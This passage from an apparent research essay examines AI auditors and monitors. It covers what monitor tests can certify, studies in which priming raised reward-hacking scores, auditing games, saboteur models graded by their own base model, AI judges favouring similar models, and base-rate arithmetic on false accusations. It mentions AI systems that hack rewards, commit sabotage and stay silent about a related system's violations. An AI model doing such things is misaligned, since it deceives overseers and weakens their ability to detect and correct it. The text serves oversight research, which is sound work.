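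- An agent's reply depends only on the present input, so it has no memory of earlier tests. Any randomness counts as part of the input.
- An agent either distinguishes two inputs or does not. In practice, people and AI systems can partly distinguish them.
- The evaluator tries every input in the range that it wants to certify, which is impossible for anything as varied as ordinary language.

If the evaluator can't control the randomness, an examinee that merges two inputs may pass by luck. Mahran shows that the chance of passing on both is at most 1/4, or at most (1/4)^m if the evaluator tries each input m times. The theory covers only whether an examinee can tell inputs apart, so a program that copies its input passes the judge's test perfectly without being able to solve anything.

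The results follow quickly from the definitions, but they are useful because they replace the vague question of whether a monitor is any good with the precise question of which cases it distinguishes that other monitors treat as the same. An auditor can answer the precise question only for cases it can describe, which excludes violations it has not conceived of.

### Whether AI auditors widen human awareness

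Human auditors can use other AI systems as additional monitors that perceive different things. These systems can search far more than people can. The researcher in Anthropic's game could not have held thousands of conversations in two hours, but could have judged the most suspicious ones if an AI system had held them. An AI auditor may also know more about chemistry, law and programming than any one person, and so link facts that no human specialist would have connected.

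However, what an AI auditor finds depends partly on what people tell it to look for. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used one AI model to question another, while a panel of models scored the answers from 1 to 10. When the auditor also received records of how the target had behaved on a related test of reward hacking, the reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

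The auditors had also received the abstract of the paper that introduced the test, and most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract without any records. A paragraph describing how models cheat on impossible tasks was apparently enough to help the auditors construct such tasks. However, each average came from only about 20 audits, and the effect disappeared when the researchers framed the behaviour differently. Extra material had no consistent effect for the other two kinds of misconduct they studied.

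A suggestion can also narrow the search. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing games, auditors that read another auditor's summaries questioned the target about a third as often. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found.

Human blind spots can therefore pass to an AI auditor through its instructions and through its training, since AI models learn largely from what people have written. An auditor and the system it examines may even share an origin. Treutlein and colleagues, for instance, checked that their saboteurs had learned to commit sabotage by using the model they had made them from as a grader. That worked for the sabotage they had planned, but a concept missing from the original model might be missing from both the grader and the saboteurs.

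Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Mahran, found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Such judges can agree with one another and all be wrong. Auditors from different companies, with different training data and methods, should share fewer blind spots, but nobody can confirm this for violations that none of them has reported.

An AI auditor that finds a new violation also has to tell people about it. If the auditor belongs to the same family of systems as the one it inspects, or would lose from disclosing the violation, it may have the same reason to stay silent as the broker in Piermont's procedure.

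People then have to decide whether to believe the report. If the breach is explainable, they can usually check it themselves by repeating the conversation that triggered the behaviour, which the auditor can supply. They can then add the violation to the list, and the auditor has widened human awareness in the full sense.

If people can observe a breach only through its effects, the auditor can predict those effects instead of explaining the breach. It might predict that one server will use 4% more electricity than its recorded work requires whenever the system processes a certain kind of file. People could measure this without understanding the reason, just as someone from the 11th century could switch on an air conditioner and feel the room cool. A series of correct and surprising predictions would justify some trust in the auditor. This method would improve detection, but people still wouldn't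 have the concept they need to understand the breach.

When people cannot recognise a breach, they have neither an explanation they can follow nor an effect they can check. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 AI systems commit such a breach, and that an auditor accuses 80% of the guilty systems and 5% of the innocent ones. It will make 8 correct accusations and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% will be correct. If a second auditor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 72% of the systems that both accuse will be guilty. If the two always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 14%. Nobody can find out whether their mistakes are independent or identical without already knowing which systems are guilty.

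In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) ask who audits an AI auditor. They propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which auditors continuously estimate the risk that a system violates some measurable requirement. They acknowledge that this requires a measurable definition of safety. They write that much current work relies on the idea that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", which by definition leaves out unrecognised breaches.
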